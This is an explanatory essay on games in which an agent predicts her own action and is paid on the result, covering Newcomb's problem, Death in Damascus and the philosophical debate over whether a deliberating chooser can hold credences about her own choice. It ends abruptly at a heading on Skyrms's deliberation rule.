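# Games in which you predict your own action and are scored on it

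## Guessing your own next act: four small games

A self-prediction game is a decision problem in which an agent writes down what it is about to do, then acts, and earns an amount of money that depends on whether the act matches the prediction. Decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose, usually starts from cases where a forecast doesn't affect the thing being forecast. For example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't change the weather by forecasting it. But forecasting her own next act may change what she does, and she can choose the act whatever she forecast. Philosophers disagree about what a rational player should predict, what she should then do, and whether some of these games have a right answer.

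### The card game

The smallest of these games uses one card, with the sentence "You will write NO here" printed above a blank space. The player must write either YES or NO in the space to predict whether that will happen. Both answers are false. If she writes YES, she has predicted that NO will appear in the space, but YES appears instead. If she writes NO, she has predicted that NO won't appear, but it does.

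The idea comes from a bar bet by Martin Gardner, the American writer on mathematical puzzles. In *New Mathematical Diversions*, Gardner (1995) tells a story in which a mathematician called Apollinax describes a future event on a file card and has the narrator pocket the card unread. The narrator then writes "Yes" or "No" on a second card to predict whether the event will happen before six o'clock, and puts that card in his left trouser pocket. A wrong answer costs him ten cents and a right one wins him a million dollars. Apollinax tells him that he has a one in two chance of being right, which would make the bet worth almost $500,000 to him. But the event described on the first card is that the narrator will put a card on which he has written "No" in his left trouser pocket, so if he follows the instructions, either answer will be wrong.

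Gardner first published the bet as "Brain Popper" in March 1961 in *Ibidem*, a Canadian magic magazine, according to Conjuring Archive's *10 entries in Games / Paradoxes*. He also points to a very similar example in John Kemeny's 1959 book *A Philosopher Looks at Science*, which uses a computer and an electric fan instead of a person and a card. In Gardner's shortest version, which needs no props, you ask someone to predict, by saying yes or no, whether their next word will be "no".

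A narrator who knew what was on the hidden card could beat the trouser-pocket version. He could write "No", drop his card on the floor instead of pocketing it, and collect the million, because the event would then not occur, just as he had predicted. This works only because writing the answer is separate from the event it is about. The spoken version removes that separation, and so does the card with the blank space, where the event to be guessed is the writing of the guess.

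The card game doesn't prove Apollinax's claim that nobody could predict some parts of the future, even with total information about the universe. A bystander with a card of her own could watch the player, work out that he is about to write NO, and record a true prediction. The player may also know that he is about to write NO, but he can't report it truthfully in the space on his card. Gardner makes no large claim for the puzzle in his own voice and calls it a version of the liar paradox, the sentence that declares itself false. That description is a bit loose, since the liar sentence yields a contradiction whether it is taken as true or false, while both answers on the card are merely false.

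A closer parallel may be what the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen named a pragmatic paradox, a statement that is made false by being uttered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives "I am not speaking now" as an example of a consistent sentence that could never come out true. But anyone can say the opposite, "I am speaking now", and be right, whereas on the card the denial fails too.

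### The matching game and its variants

In the other three games, the prediction and the act are separate again. The player writes a word and then acts, so she can make the word true or false by what she does. In each game the two possible acts are LEFT and RIGHT (two buttons, say), and she knows all the payments in advance and cares only about the money.

In the **matching game** she writes LEFT or RIGHT, then presses a button, and earns $10 if the button matches the word and nothing if it doesn't. Whichever word she writes, she then presses the matching button to earn the $10, so either prediction will be correct.

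A few terms make it easier to compare this game with the next ones. The *guess* is the player's prediction of her own act, written down before she acts. In this game it names a single act, but in others it may give a probability. The *response function*, f, gives the act that follows each written guess. A *self-confirming guess* is one that comes true once written. It is a fixed point of f, an input that the function returns unchanged. In the matching game, f(LEFT) = LEFT and f(RIGHT) = RIGHT, so both guesses are fixed points.

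The same structure appears whenever people hear a forecast of their own behaviour. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, contrasts such forecasts with weather forecasts, because people who learn what a forecaster expects of them can adapt and make the forecast false. A forecaster who wants to be right has to look for a fixed point, a forecast that stays true after people hear it. In the matching game, the player makes the forecast herself, so she hears it at once.

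In the second game, the player still earns $10 for a match, but she also earns a bonus for pressing RIGHT, whatever she wrote. Suppose the bonus is $4. If she wrote LEFT, she earns $10 by pressing LEFT and $4 by pressing RIGHT, so she presses LEFT. If she wrote RIGHT, she earns $14 by pressing RIGHT and nothing by pressing LEFT, so she presses RIGHT. Both guesses are still self-confirming, but RIGHT pays more, so a player who looks ahead writes RIGHT. If the bonus is $12 instead, a player who wrote LEFT earns $10 by pressing LEFT and $12 by pressing RIGHT, so she presses RIGHT and makes her guess false. Only RIGHT is now self-confirming. The switch comes at a bonus of exactly $10, where a player who wrote LEFT is indifferent between the two buttons, and her guess is true only if she breaks the tie by pressing LEFT.

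In the **contrary game**, neither button has a bonus. A match pays $10 as before, and a mismatch pays $15, so whichever word the player writes, she does better to press the other button. The response function swaps the two words, f(LEFT) = RIGHT and f(RIGHT) = LEFT, and has no fixed point.

| Game | After writing LEFT | After writing RIGHT | Self-confirming guesses | Most she can earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
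| Matching | LEFT ($10 against $0) | RIGHT ($10 against $0) | both | $10 |
| $4 extra for RIGHT | LEFT ($10 against $4) | RIGHT ($14 against $0) | both | $14 |
| $12 extra for RIGHT | RIGHT ($12 against $10) | RIGHT ($22 against $0) | RIGHT | $22 |
| Contrary | RIGHT ($15 against $10) | LEFT ($15 against $10) | none | $15 |

### No true guess, but a best plan

In the contrary game (last row), the player can write LEFT and press RIGHT, or write RIGHT and press LEFT, and she gets $15 either way, as the final column shows. These are her two best plans. She can see that in advance, and once she has written her word she has no reason to abandon the plan. The game lacks only a true guess, so it isn't a paradox like the card game, where both answers cost the player a dime and there is nothing to plan.

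I think most readers will find that the contrary game looks worse than it is because they confuse what the player writes with what she believes. She doesn't have to believe what she writes, any more than an actor has to believe his lines. She writes LEFT while fully expecting to press RIGHT. Her expectation is correct. Only the written prediction is false, and the rules reward her for that.

Even when a true guess is possible, a false one can pay more. Suppose that the contrary game also pays an extra $6 for pressing RIGHT. After writing RIGHT, the player gets $16 for pressing RIGHT and $15 for pressing LEFT, so the guess RIGHT now confirms itself. But after writing LEFT, she gets $21 for pressing RIGHT. A player who insisted on a true guess would therefore earn $5 less than one who wrote LEFT and pressed RIGHT.

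The contrary game loosely resembles a thought experiment that Michael Scriven published in 1964, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Avoider wants above all to escape prediction and would act against any forecast he saw, so Predictor has to hide the forecast from him. In the contrary game, one person plays both roles. She can't hide her guess from herself, but she doesn't need to, because she gains when it's wrong.

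### When the reasoning does go in a circle

In this game, a hypothetical brain scanner replaces the written prediction. Just before the player presses a button, it registers which one she expects to press. Pressing the button she expected to press pays $10, and pressing the other pays $15. If she is confident that she will press LEFT, RIGHT pays more, so she has a reason to switch. If she changes her plan and knows it, she is now confident that she will press RIGHT, and LEFT pays more. In the contrary game, she could write a false prediction and keep a true belief about her plan. Here the payment depends on the belief itself, which changes whenever her plan does, so she can't keep a firm expectation once she thinks about it.

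Economists have a framework for payments of this sort, called psychological game theory. Battigalli and Dufwenberg explain in *Psychological Game Theory* (2019) that a player's payoff in a psychological game can depend on what someone believed, as well as on what the players did, which is all that matters in a standard game. The belief may be the player's own. For example, how much a poor result disappoints her depends on what she expected, which depends partly on what she planned to do. Her plan is therefore rational only if it is consistent with her beliefs.

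Their opening example shows how an onlooker's expectations can lead someone to act against them. A person rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives that much money, except that a six counts as zero. She doesn't mind lying, but she minds looking like a liar. Her satisfaction is the payment minus θ times the amount by which the onlooker thinks she has overstated her roll, where θ ≥ 0 measures how much she minds. If the onlooker expects honest reports, a 5 arouses no suspicion, so she should report 5 whatever she rolled. If the onlooker expects everyone to report 5, the onlooker learns nothing about the roll from a 5 and assumes the average overstatement of 2.5, so reporting 5 is worth 5 − 2.5θ to her. Reporting 0 is worth 0, since nobody can suspect her of overstating, and this is better than reporting 5 when θ is greater than 2. Neither expectation can then be correct. Battigalli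 and Dufwenberg show that behaviour and expectation can still match, with people lying to some extent.

The swap is much the same in the contrary game, but the player can't decide what the onlooker expects the way she can decide which word to write.

### Newcomb's problem

In the best-known problem of this family, the payment depends on someone else's prediction. The physicist William Newcomb invented it, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A being has predicted the choices of many people, including the player's own, and so far as she knows has never been wrong. Box 1 holds $1,000, and Box 2 holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only Box 2. The being put the million in Box 2 if it predicted that she would take only that box. It left Box 2 empty if it predicted that she would take both or let a random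 event decide, so she gains no advantage by tossing a coin. The being made its prediction and either filled Box 2 or left it empty before she chooses. She knows all of this, and the being knows that she does.

One standard argument for taking only Box 2 compares expected values. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives the figures for a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. Taking only Box 2 gives a 99 percent chance of $1,000,000, which is worth $990,000 on average. Taking both boxes gives a 99 percent chance of $1,000 and a 1 percent chance of $1,001,000, which is worth $11,000 on average. At these stakes, taking only Box 2 has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

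The dominance argument favours taking both boxes. The million is either in Box 2 or it isn't, and nothing the player does now can change that. If it's there, both boxes give her $1,001,000 and Box 2 alone gives $1,000,000. If it isn't, both give her $1,000 and Box 2 alone gives nothing. Either way, she is $1,000 better off taking both.

Behind the two arguments stand two general theories. *Evidential decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. For each act it takes the possible payments and weights them by the probability of each state of the world given that act:

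V(act) = Σ P(state | act) × payment(act, state)

Taking only Box 2 would be excellent news, because it is strong evidence that the million is inside. *Causal decision theory* is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* describes how to work these out: keep the world as it is up to the moment of the act, change only the act, and let events run forward from there. When the states are ones that the act can't influence, such as the contents of a sealed box, the weights are the plain probabilities of the states and are the same for every act:

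U(act) = Σ P(state) × payment(act, state)

With the same weights for both acts, the extra $1,000 always tips the balance, and the causal theorist takes both boxes.

An obvious reply to the dominance argument is that it applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and here they aren't. Nozick rejected this reply in his original paper because he thought dominance could be set aside only if the act influences the state, and a link between their probabilities isn't enough. He went over his reasons again in a commentary on readers' letters, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974). In his example, a man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of the two died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a leaning towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball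 player. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball on the grounds that an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene, since his choice of career has no influence on who his father was.

The example is a strong one, but it doesn't finish the argument, and Nozick says as much. Whatever makes the gene case easy and the box case hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. He puts the same demand to the other side. One reader held that the problem is equivalent to one in which the player moves first and openly, so that the being simply sees what she does. That reader, too, owes an explanation of why the box case seems so much harder than the open one. (In the matching and contrary games the player really does write first and openly, which is why they cause so little trouble.)

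Of the first 148 letters from magazine readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking only Box 2 and 37 favoured taking both. Thirteen writers said the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, four said no such predictor could exist, and five recommended cheating. These readers were not a representative sample, and professional philosophers lean the other way. In a 2020 survey, according to *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, 39.0 percent chose both boxes and 31.2 percent chose one. People who take both boxes also disagree about why. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give counterexamples to the causal version of the dominance principle and defend taking both boxes on other grounds.

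Where is the circle in all this? It lies in what the player should expect to find in Box 2. The being's prediction tracks her choice, so her estimate of the contents depends on what she thinks she'll choose, and she is still choosing. Call the probability that she gives to her own doing of an act, while she is still choosing, her *act credence*. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, whichever way people choose, the causal theorist's expected values move with it:

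| Act credence for taking only Box 2 | Chance that the million is there | Only Box 2 | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0% | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The evidential theorist compares the $990,000 in the top row with the $11,000 in the bottom row. The causal theorist compares the two figures within a row. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in every row, so her causal ranking of the acts stays the same even though the amounts vary by almost a million dollars with her act credence. The circle therefore does no harm to her choice here, but it does with other payments. In Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever city he has predicted his victim will visit, so each choice is a reason to prefer the other, much as it was with the brain scanner. The left-hand column of the table also makes sense only if a person who is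 still deciding can assign a probability to her own choice, which a number of philosophers deny.

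## The dispute over whether a chooser can forecast the choice

The Newcomb table listed act credences of 100, 50 and 0 percent for taking only Box 2. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), argued that the player should have no act credence while she is still choosing. If he was right, a player who writes down a guess about her next act isn't reporting how likely she thinks it is, because she has no opinion about that.

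Levi claimed that a person can't coherently forecast a choice and make it at the same time. An example in Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives this idea some intuitive appeal. A friend expects to gamble away a windfall. You suggest better uses for the money, such as repairs, and he agrees that they would be better. But he says he is only predicting that he will gamble, not recommending it, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His forecast may be excellent, but he is wrong to treat his own conduct as something to speculate about when it is his to decide. The example shows only that a forecast can't replace a decision, which is a weaker claim than Levi's.

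### A weak thesis and a strong one

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separated two versions of the claim. On the weak thesis, someone who is choosing doesn't give a probability of 0 or 1 to any of her options. On the strong thesis, she gives them no probability at all. A long list of philosophers have held some form of the weak thesis. The main defenders of the strong one are Levi and Wolfgang Spohn. (Haim Gaifman also bars act credences, on the grounds that reasoning with them goes in a circle.)

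Levi thought the weak thesis needed to be stated more precisely. A chooser can be certain that she'll take one of her options, so not all certainty about the choice is a problem. An event with probability 0 can also still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads could fail to settle at one half, even though the probability of that is 0. In Levi's version, the chooser must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out.

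The strong thesis covers only the choice she is making now. Levi let her give probabilities to other people's choices and to her own later ones. But the gap in her opinions spreads. Suppose the Newcomb player thinks the predictor is 99 percent accurate whichever way she chooses. Let p be her probability that the million is in Box 2, and x her act credence for taking only that box. Then

p = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), so x = (p − 0.01) / 0.98

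If she thinks it 50 percent likely that the million is there, her act credence must also be 50 percent. So without an act credence, she has no probability for the contents of the box. Levi accepted this and concluded that Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually pose it, isn't a proper decision problem. Rabinowicz thinks the thesis matters less. An evidential theorist needs only the probabilities of outcomes given each act, which she can have without a probability for the act. The dominance argument for taking both boxes doesn't require a probability for the act either, since taking both pays more whether or not the million is there.

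### Spohn: the number has no work to do

Spohn's simplest argument, which Rabinowicz quotes, is that act credences play no part in choosing. The agent picks the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". If act a is worth 5 to her and act b is worth 3, she does a, whether she first thought it 10 or 90 percent likely. The formulas for V and U in the previous section support this, because neither contains the probability of the act.

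Rabinowicz makes three replies. First, act credences can be useless without being harmful. An agent may come to a choice with a well-founded forecast of what she'll do, and she has no reason to discard it, because starting to deliberate gives her no new evidence against it. Second, he thinks the forecast can save effort, since an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose deserves little of her time. Third, it's hard to describe deliberation in a case like Death in Damascus without act credences, because the agent's leaning towards one city changes where she expects to meet Death, which in turn changes her leaning.

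Spohn answered that the last two replies turn decision theory into a theory of how people deliberate, which is a different subject. That seems fair, but it doesn't answer the point about throwing away a good forecast. He has a reason to leave act credences out of the formula for choosing, but that doesn't show that the chooser has none.

### Levi's argument from betting

Levi's argument starts from a common way of measuring belief. An agent's *betting rate* for an event is the highest price she would pay for a bet on it, divided by what the bet pays if she wins. If she would pay up to 90 for a bet that pays 200, her betting rate is 0.45. For an ordinary event such as rain, it's natural to treat her betting rate as her probability.

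In the next case, the event is her own act. She can do a (worth 5) or b (worth 3), and someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she does a. She now has four options instead of two, because she can combine either act with taking or refusing the bet. The middle column shows what each option is worth if the bet costs C. The right-hand column shows the same for a bet that instead pays 10 if she does b.

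| What she does | Bet on a | Bet on b |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bet and does a | 15 − C | 5 − C |
| Takes the bet and does b | 3 − C | 13 − C |
| Refuses the bet and does a | 5 | 5 |
| Refuses the bet and does b | 3 | 3 |

Without the bet on a, the best she can do is 5. If she buys the bet for C and does a, she gets 15 − C, which is at least 5 when C is 10 or less. So she'll pay up to 10, and her betting rate for a is 10/10 = 1.

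Levi assumed, for the sake of argument, that this betting rate is also her credence. If so, she is certain that she'll do a. But on the weak thesis she can choose only among acts that she hasn't ruled out, so b is no longer an option for her. The same is true of every other choice (where several acts tie for best, she is certain that she'll do one of them). Her only options are therefore always the acts that a theory of rational choice would recommend, so there is never anything for the theory to rule out. Levi called this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and he avoided it by denying that she has credences about her own acts.

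Still, he accepted that an agent who had act credences wouldn't be contradicting herself. She could even keep them, provided she never used them to work out expected values, but he saw no point in having such probabilities.

The bet on b leads more quickly to the same conclusion, that these betting rates can't be probabilities. Taking the bet and doing b is at least as good as refusing it and doing a as long as 13 − C is 5 or more, so she'll pay up to 8. Her betting rate for b is 0.8, and the two rates add up to 1.8. Since she'll do exactly one of the two acts, her probabilities for them would have to add up to 1. This argument needs neither the weak thesis nor a worry about empty theories. Rabinowicz noticed a similar problem with ties. If a and b were equally good, Levi's method would give each of them a betting rate of 1. Levi replied that no rational agent would pay full price for both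 bets, and that a tie settles only the rate for "a or b". He was right about an agent who is offered both bets together, but the problem remains when the bets are offered one at a time.

Her betting rate for b varies with the prize. Doing b instead of a costs her 2, so she'll take any bet on b that nets her at least 2. She'd pay up to 2 for a prize of 4, 8 for a prize of 10, and 98 for a prize of 100, which gives betting rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.98. Spohn had already made the general point in 1977 that an agent's willingness to bet on her own act depends on the net gain, not the odds.

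Betting rates that add up to more than 1 normally expose a person to a sure loss. Someone who pays 10 for a bet on rain and 8 for a bet on no rain, where the winning bet returns 10, spends 18 to get back 10. But a bookmaker can't do this to our agent. Once she has bought the bet on a for 10, doing a will bring in 15. Buying a second bet, on b, and then doing b would bring in 13 minus the price of that bet, so she turns it down. Her prices are sensible, but they depend on what she would gain from each act and don't show how likely she thinks she is to do it.

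### Rabinowicz: bets taken on their own

Rabinowicz objected that Levi had shown only that the agent is willing to take the bet and do a, which doesn't imply that she is willing to take the bet considered on its own. At a price of 10, the bet on a can at best break even, so she should refuse it if she has any doubt that she'll do a. If she is 90 percent sure, the bet on its own is worth only 9 to her. Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is ready to change lanes and accelerate, but who isn't ready to accelerate if he doubts that he'll change lanes.

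In 2007 Levi replied that such doubts do not apply to this case. The agent controls both the bet and the act, so she can choose "take the bet and do a", and if she chooses it, it will happen. If she considers the bet alone and wonders whether she'll do a, she is treating a as out of her control. She can then give it an ordinary probability, but she is no longer deliberating about it.

Levi has the stronger argument here, at least about the four options, but Rabinowicz had already conceded most of it in 2002. He agreed that if every probability has to be a betting rate, a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her options, and he took this as a reason to give up the link between probabilities and betting rates. An offer to bet on her act changes her reasons for doing it, so the price she'll pay can't show what she thought before the offer. The dispute therefore depends on whether a credence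 has to show up in bets, which can't be settled from the table.

Rabinowicz also looked for a bet that would not change the agent's reasons for acting. If the act is in the future, she might take a bet and immediately forget it, so that it wouldn't motivate her when the time came. She has no time to forget if she is choosing now, so he proposed a deal in which she accepts a price for a bet on action *a* without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell the bet. A buyer gains if she does *a* and a seller loses, so while she has no idea which she will be, the deal gives her no extra reason to do *a* or to avoid it.

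Suppose the bet pays 10 and her act credence for a is 0.7. At a price of 6, buying is worth 7 − 6 = 1 to her and selling is worth −1. At 8, buying is worth −1 and selling is worth 1. At 7, both are worth 0. If she judges the deal by the worse of the two cases, she'll accept it only at 7, and dividing that price by the payout gives her act credence, 7/10. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance about which side she'll be on is rare, and that under other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's, she would refuse even at 7. The method is fragile, but it gives some sense to the idea that she has an act credence that ordinary bets fail to measure.

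### Joyce: beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, went further in a 2002 reply to Levi, holding that an agent needs beliefs about her own acts to see herself as an agent. Liu and Price (2019) quote the reply at length and examine it closely in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*.

Joyce distinguishes an act from the decision to do it. An agent who regards an act as under her control believes that deciding on it will bring it about, so her probability for the act, given that she decides on it, is 1. Joyce thinks that she can't have this conditional probability without also having an unconditional probability for the decision, and so for the act. This step is open to doubt because, as Liu and Price point out, many writers treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Frank Ramsey did in the 1920s. On that approach, she can know what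 would follow from each decision without having any opinion about which she'll make.

Joyce puts more weight on an account of how people reach decisions. The agent's confidence in "I decide to do *a*" rises as *a* looks better to her and falls as it looks worse. She normally stops deliberating when she is certain one way or the other, and by then she has decided. Growing more confident of something because it looks attractive is normally wishful thinking, but under the right conditions, beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. If believing that she'll decide on *a* leads her to decide on it, she gains evidence for the belief as she forms it. Joyce takes this idea from David Velleman, who calls it epistemic freedom. Such a belief is much like a self-confirming guess in the matching game.

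Joyce (2007) concludes in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. The friend with the windfall has a long record of gambling, but while he is deciding, he doesn't have to base his beliefs about what he'll do on that record.

Joyce agrees with Spohn and Levi that act credences don't justify anything. He calls it "always fallacious" to reason that one is likely to do something and therefore should. That is too strong. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Amanda Askell imagines Bob, who enjoys doing the opposite of what he or anyone else predicts. If Bob expects to do a, that is a good reason for him to do b. The brain scanner that paid $15 for defying one's own expectation gave the player the same kind of reason. Joyce could say that in these cases the expectation is one of the facts that determine the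 payoff, but still isn't a weight in the sum. But Bob remains a problem for Joyce's account of deciding, because he doesn't meet the conditions under which beliefs about one's own acts are self-fulfilling. The more confident he becomes that he'll do a, the better b looks to him, so these beliefs tend to defeat themselves.

### Hájek: nothing special about one's own acts

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), defends act credences without giving them any special status. A diner deciding between red and white wine doesn't know which she'll have, and probability is the usual tool for handling uncertainty. She can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that a shot of petrol is less likely than either. Someone with two job offers may become more confident that she will accept one of them when the dean adds $10,000 to its salary,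 even if she hasn't finished deliberating. If the strong thesis were true, she would lose all such probabilities when she began to deliberate and regain them when she stopped, without having learned anything to justify either change.

Hájek also describes a case in which you know a lot about an agent's options, tastes and habits, and have used this knowledge to form a view of what she'll choose. You then discover that the agent is you. It would be odd if you suddenly stopped having a view.

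Hájek then turns to the arguments from agency. Huw Price had argued that an agent has no evidence, from her own perspective, about how she'll choose. Hájek replies that she usually has more evidence than anyone else, since she knows her past choices and may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. Price had also argued that her authority over her own acts trumps any merely predictive evidence. Hájek replies that, in that case, onlookers should be the ones with no credence about her choice, since they lack the evidence that trumps their own. Another argument, which Jennie Louise set out without endorsing, is that predicting your own act means regarding yourself as an object moved by outside causes. But your friends predict what you'll order without denying that you are an agent, and it's unclear why you couldn't do the same.

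Hájek's replies to Levi's worry about empty theories are uneven. He points out that when two wines are equally good, the diner may rationally choose either, but she still faces a real choice. She might toss a coin and give each wine a probability of one half. This does little to weaken Levi's position, because he needed only that a theory of choice *sometimes* rules something out. Hájek's better reply is that someone can be certain she'll choose rationally without knowing which option is rational. While she is working that out, the worse options remain serious possibilities. She also needn't be certain of her own rationality, and rarely has the evidence for it. Levi's agent with acts worth 5 and 3 has already worked out which act is better. Most of what people call deliberation happens before that point, and Levi's argument gives no reason to expect certainty during it.

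Hájek also rejects the arguments from betting and decision theory, and thinks that gaps in a person's credences would cause serious problems. Suppose you assign no probability to a proposition G, and can choose between getting $1,000,000 if G is true and getting nothing. You should obviously take the first offer, but its expected value is undefined. This is a problem for some kinds of gap. Levi has an answer, however, when G is about your own act. You can combine the prize with the act, as in the table of four options, and see that the prize is worth having without assigning G a probability.

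Hájek also sees uses for act credences. Game theorists rely on them, for instance, when they assume that all players start with the same probabilities for every combination of acts, including their own. In models by Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius, deliberation consists mostly of revising one's act credences.

### Liu and Price: looking through the question

In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price defend the strong thesis against Hájek, starting with the complaint about vanishing credences. Before lunch, Miss Marple is 75 percent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. A constable who reported during that time that she was 75 percent confident would mislead his inspector, because she held that credence before lunch and is now between credences. Anyone who takes time to think has gaps like this,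 so it isn't a problem if a person making a choice has one too.

That partly answers Hájek's complaint, but it would apply to any slow thinker on any subject. To explain why one's own acts are special, Liu and Price turn to the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe that it's raining, you consider whether it's raining rather than examine your state of mind. Moran calls the question about your belief *transparent* to the question about the weather. Similarly, if you ask yourself what you are going to do now, you normally answer by considering what to do, and you come to know what you'll do by deciding.

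Their example is a guest at a bed and breakfast. The proprietor asks whether he'll have toast this morning, and then whether he expects to order it. While he is making up his mind, he can't treat the second question as a separate request for a forecast, because it only repeats the first. This makes Hájek's case of the unknown agent seem less odd. When you discover that the agent is you, and you have a choice to make, your question changes from what she'll do to what to do.

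Liu and Price acknowledge that much depends on what words like "credence" and "agent" mean. While the guest is still deciding, a phone with access to his past orders could assign a 70 percent probability to his choosing toast. If the guest and his phone together count as one agent, then that agent has an act credence. Liu and Price reply that the phone bears no responsibility for the choice, so it isn't part of the agent in the relevant sense.

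Liu and Price think the quarrel between Joyce and Levi is also largely about words. Ramsey measured belief by people's choices among gambles. As they show, a gamble on the agent's own choice just attaches a fixed reward to that choice, so we can't learn from it what she expects to do. This is what happened with Levi's four options. Ramsey wrote that whether one will do an act isn't "an intellectual problem" for the person deciding on it. He would have called the state she reaches at the end of deliberation an intention. Joyce calls it, in part, a belief, but agrees that the agent needn't base it on evidence about what she usually does.

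The diagnosis is persuasive when applied to Joyce and Levi, but it doesn't extend to Hájek. He thinks the diner's past orders are evidence she may keep using while she chooses. Joyce thinks she may set that evidence aside, and Liu and Price think she has already done so by deliberating. They disagree about what a chooser can do with her own track record, and better definitions won't resolve that disagreement.

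### Vavova: resolutions that usually fail

Katia Vavova takes a middle position in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), where she considers harder choices. Following Berislav Marušić, she describes someone who is thinking about training for a marathon and has kept about 30 percent of her past exercise resolutions. In a second version, the training would be easy, but the organisers choose the runners by lottery and her chance of a place is 30 percent. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in both versions. Vavova thinks the would-be runner should see the two differently, because sticking to the training is up to her and winning the lottery isn't. If she also bets against herself in the first version, she treats something under her control as though it weren't, and she may bring about the failure she bet on.

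But the runner shouldn't ignore the 30 percent either. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit will find support first and won't try during a stressful month. So in Vavova's view, people can still predict an action while deliberating about it, but deliberation complicates the prediction. She sketches two ways it might do so. The runner's credence that she'll stick to the training could perhaps be higher than 30 percent even though that is her objective chance. Vavova acknowledges that this would break the usual rule that credences should match known chances. Or perhaps the runner's record is weaker evidence than the lottery odds, so she should be less sure of the 30 percent figure itself.

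Neither sketch is a worked-out theory. The marathon also may not be a counterexample to anything Levi said, because months of training consist mostly of later decisions to go out and run, and he allowed people to forecast their later decisions. The case is most relevant to guesses that someone writes well before the act, when she is partly a chooser and partly an onlooker.

### What a scored guess would measure

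Suppose the agent whose acts are worth 5 and 3 writes "70 percent" as her guess that she'll do a, and someone will pay her more the closer her guess is. For Levi and Spohn, this payment is one more bet on her own act. She chooses what to write and what to do as a package, and what she writes shows only which package she prefers. By that standard "70 percent" is a mistake, since she could have written "100 percent", done a and collected the full payment. The same reasoning applies to the matching game with the $4 bonus, where she writes RIGHT because that plan pays more, and her answer gives no further evidence of what she believed.

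Rabinowicz can accept that her act credence was 70 percent. But she had that credence before anyone offered to pay her for accuracy, and the offer gave her a new reason to do whatever she predicted. Measuring her original credence would require a payment that didn't change her motives, such as his deal in which she doesn't know whether she'll be the buyer or the seller.

Joyce would take a player's guess of 70 percent that she will do a as a measure of how far she had got in deciding. If she kept thinking, the figure would normally move to 100 or 0, and by writing a guess at that point she would be announcing her decision. Liu and Price would also treat a guess at the end as an announcement. If she arrived at 70 percent by looking up how often she had done a before, they would say that she had stopped deliberating to do so. Hájek would see nothing wrong with that method. He thinks 70 percent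 can be an ordinary forecast from her record and her present inclinations, with some allowance for the chance that she'll choose badly. Vavova would expect the figure to reflect both her record and the fact that the act is up to her, so it might differ from a bookmaker's even if neither of them had misread the evidence.

In the matching game, a player who writes LEFT and presses LEFT collects $10 whether she was forecasting her action, announcing it, or just choosing a prediction and an action that pay when combined, so her score doesn't show which of these she was doing.

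## The view that the right guess is where deliberation settles

Suppose Joyce and Hájek are right that a person can have credences about her own act while she is still choosing it. If someone has already predicted the choice, those credences are evidence about the prediction. In Newcomb's problem this evidence doesn't change the causal theorist's ranking of the options, but in some other problems it does. When the ranking changes, she becomes less confident that she'll do what she was about to do. That changes her view of the prediction, so she has to compare the options again.

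Brian Skyrms developed a theory of this loop in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. On his account, the agent keeps recalculating until her credences stop moving, and she can't settle on an act before then. Arntzenius used a version of the theory to repair causal decision theory in *No Regrets* (2007), and Joyce used another to defend it in 2012. None of them was writing about players who write down their guesses, but their view suggests that such a player, if she wants to be honest, should write the credence at which her deliberation settles.

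### Death in Damascus

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought an old story about Death into decision theory. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him the next day. He can stay where he is or travel to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if he is in the city the book names.

Suppose the predictions are right 99 percent of the time, whichever city he ends up in, and that survival is worth 1 to him and death 0. Let x be his act credence for going to Aleppo. His credence that the book says Aleppo is then 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), or 0.01 + 0.98x. He survives in Aleppo if the book says Damascus, and in Damascus if it says Aleppo, so the causal values of his options are

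U(Aleppo) = 0.99 − 0.98x

U(Damascus) = 0.01 + 0.98x

If he is sure that he'll go to Aleppo, going there is worth 0.01 and staying is worth 0.99, so he should stay. If he is sure that he'll stay, the figures swap and he should go. The two options are equally good only when he gives going a probability of 0.5, and each is then worth 0.5.

In an unequal version, the journey to Aleppo is unpleasant and lowers his payoff by 0.1 whether or not he survives. Going is now worth 0.89 − 0.98x, so the two options are equally good when x = 0.88/1.96, or about 0.45.

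### Skyrms's rule, step by step

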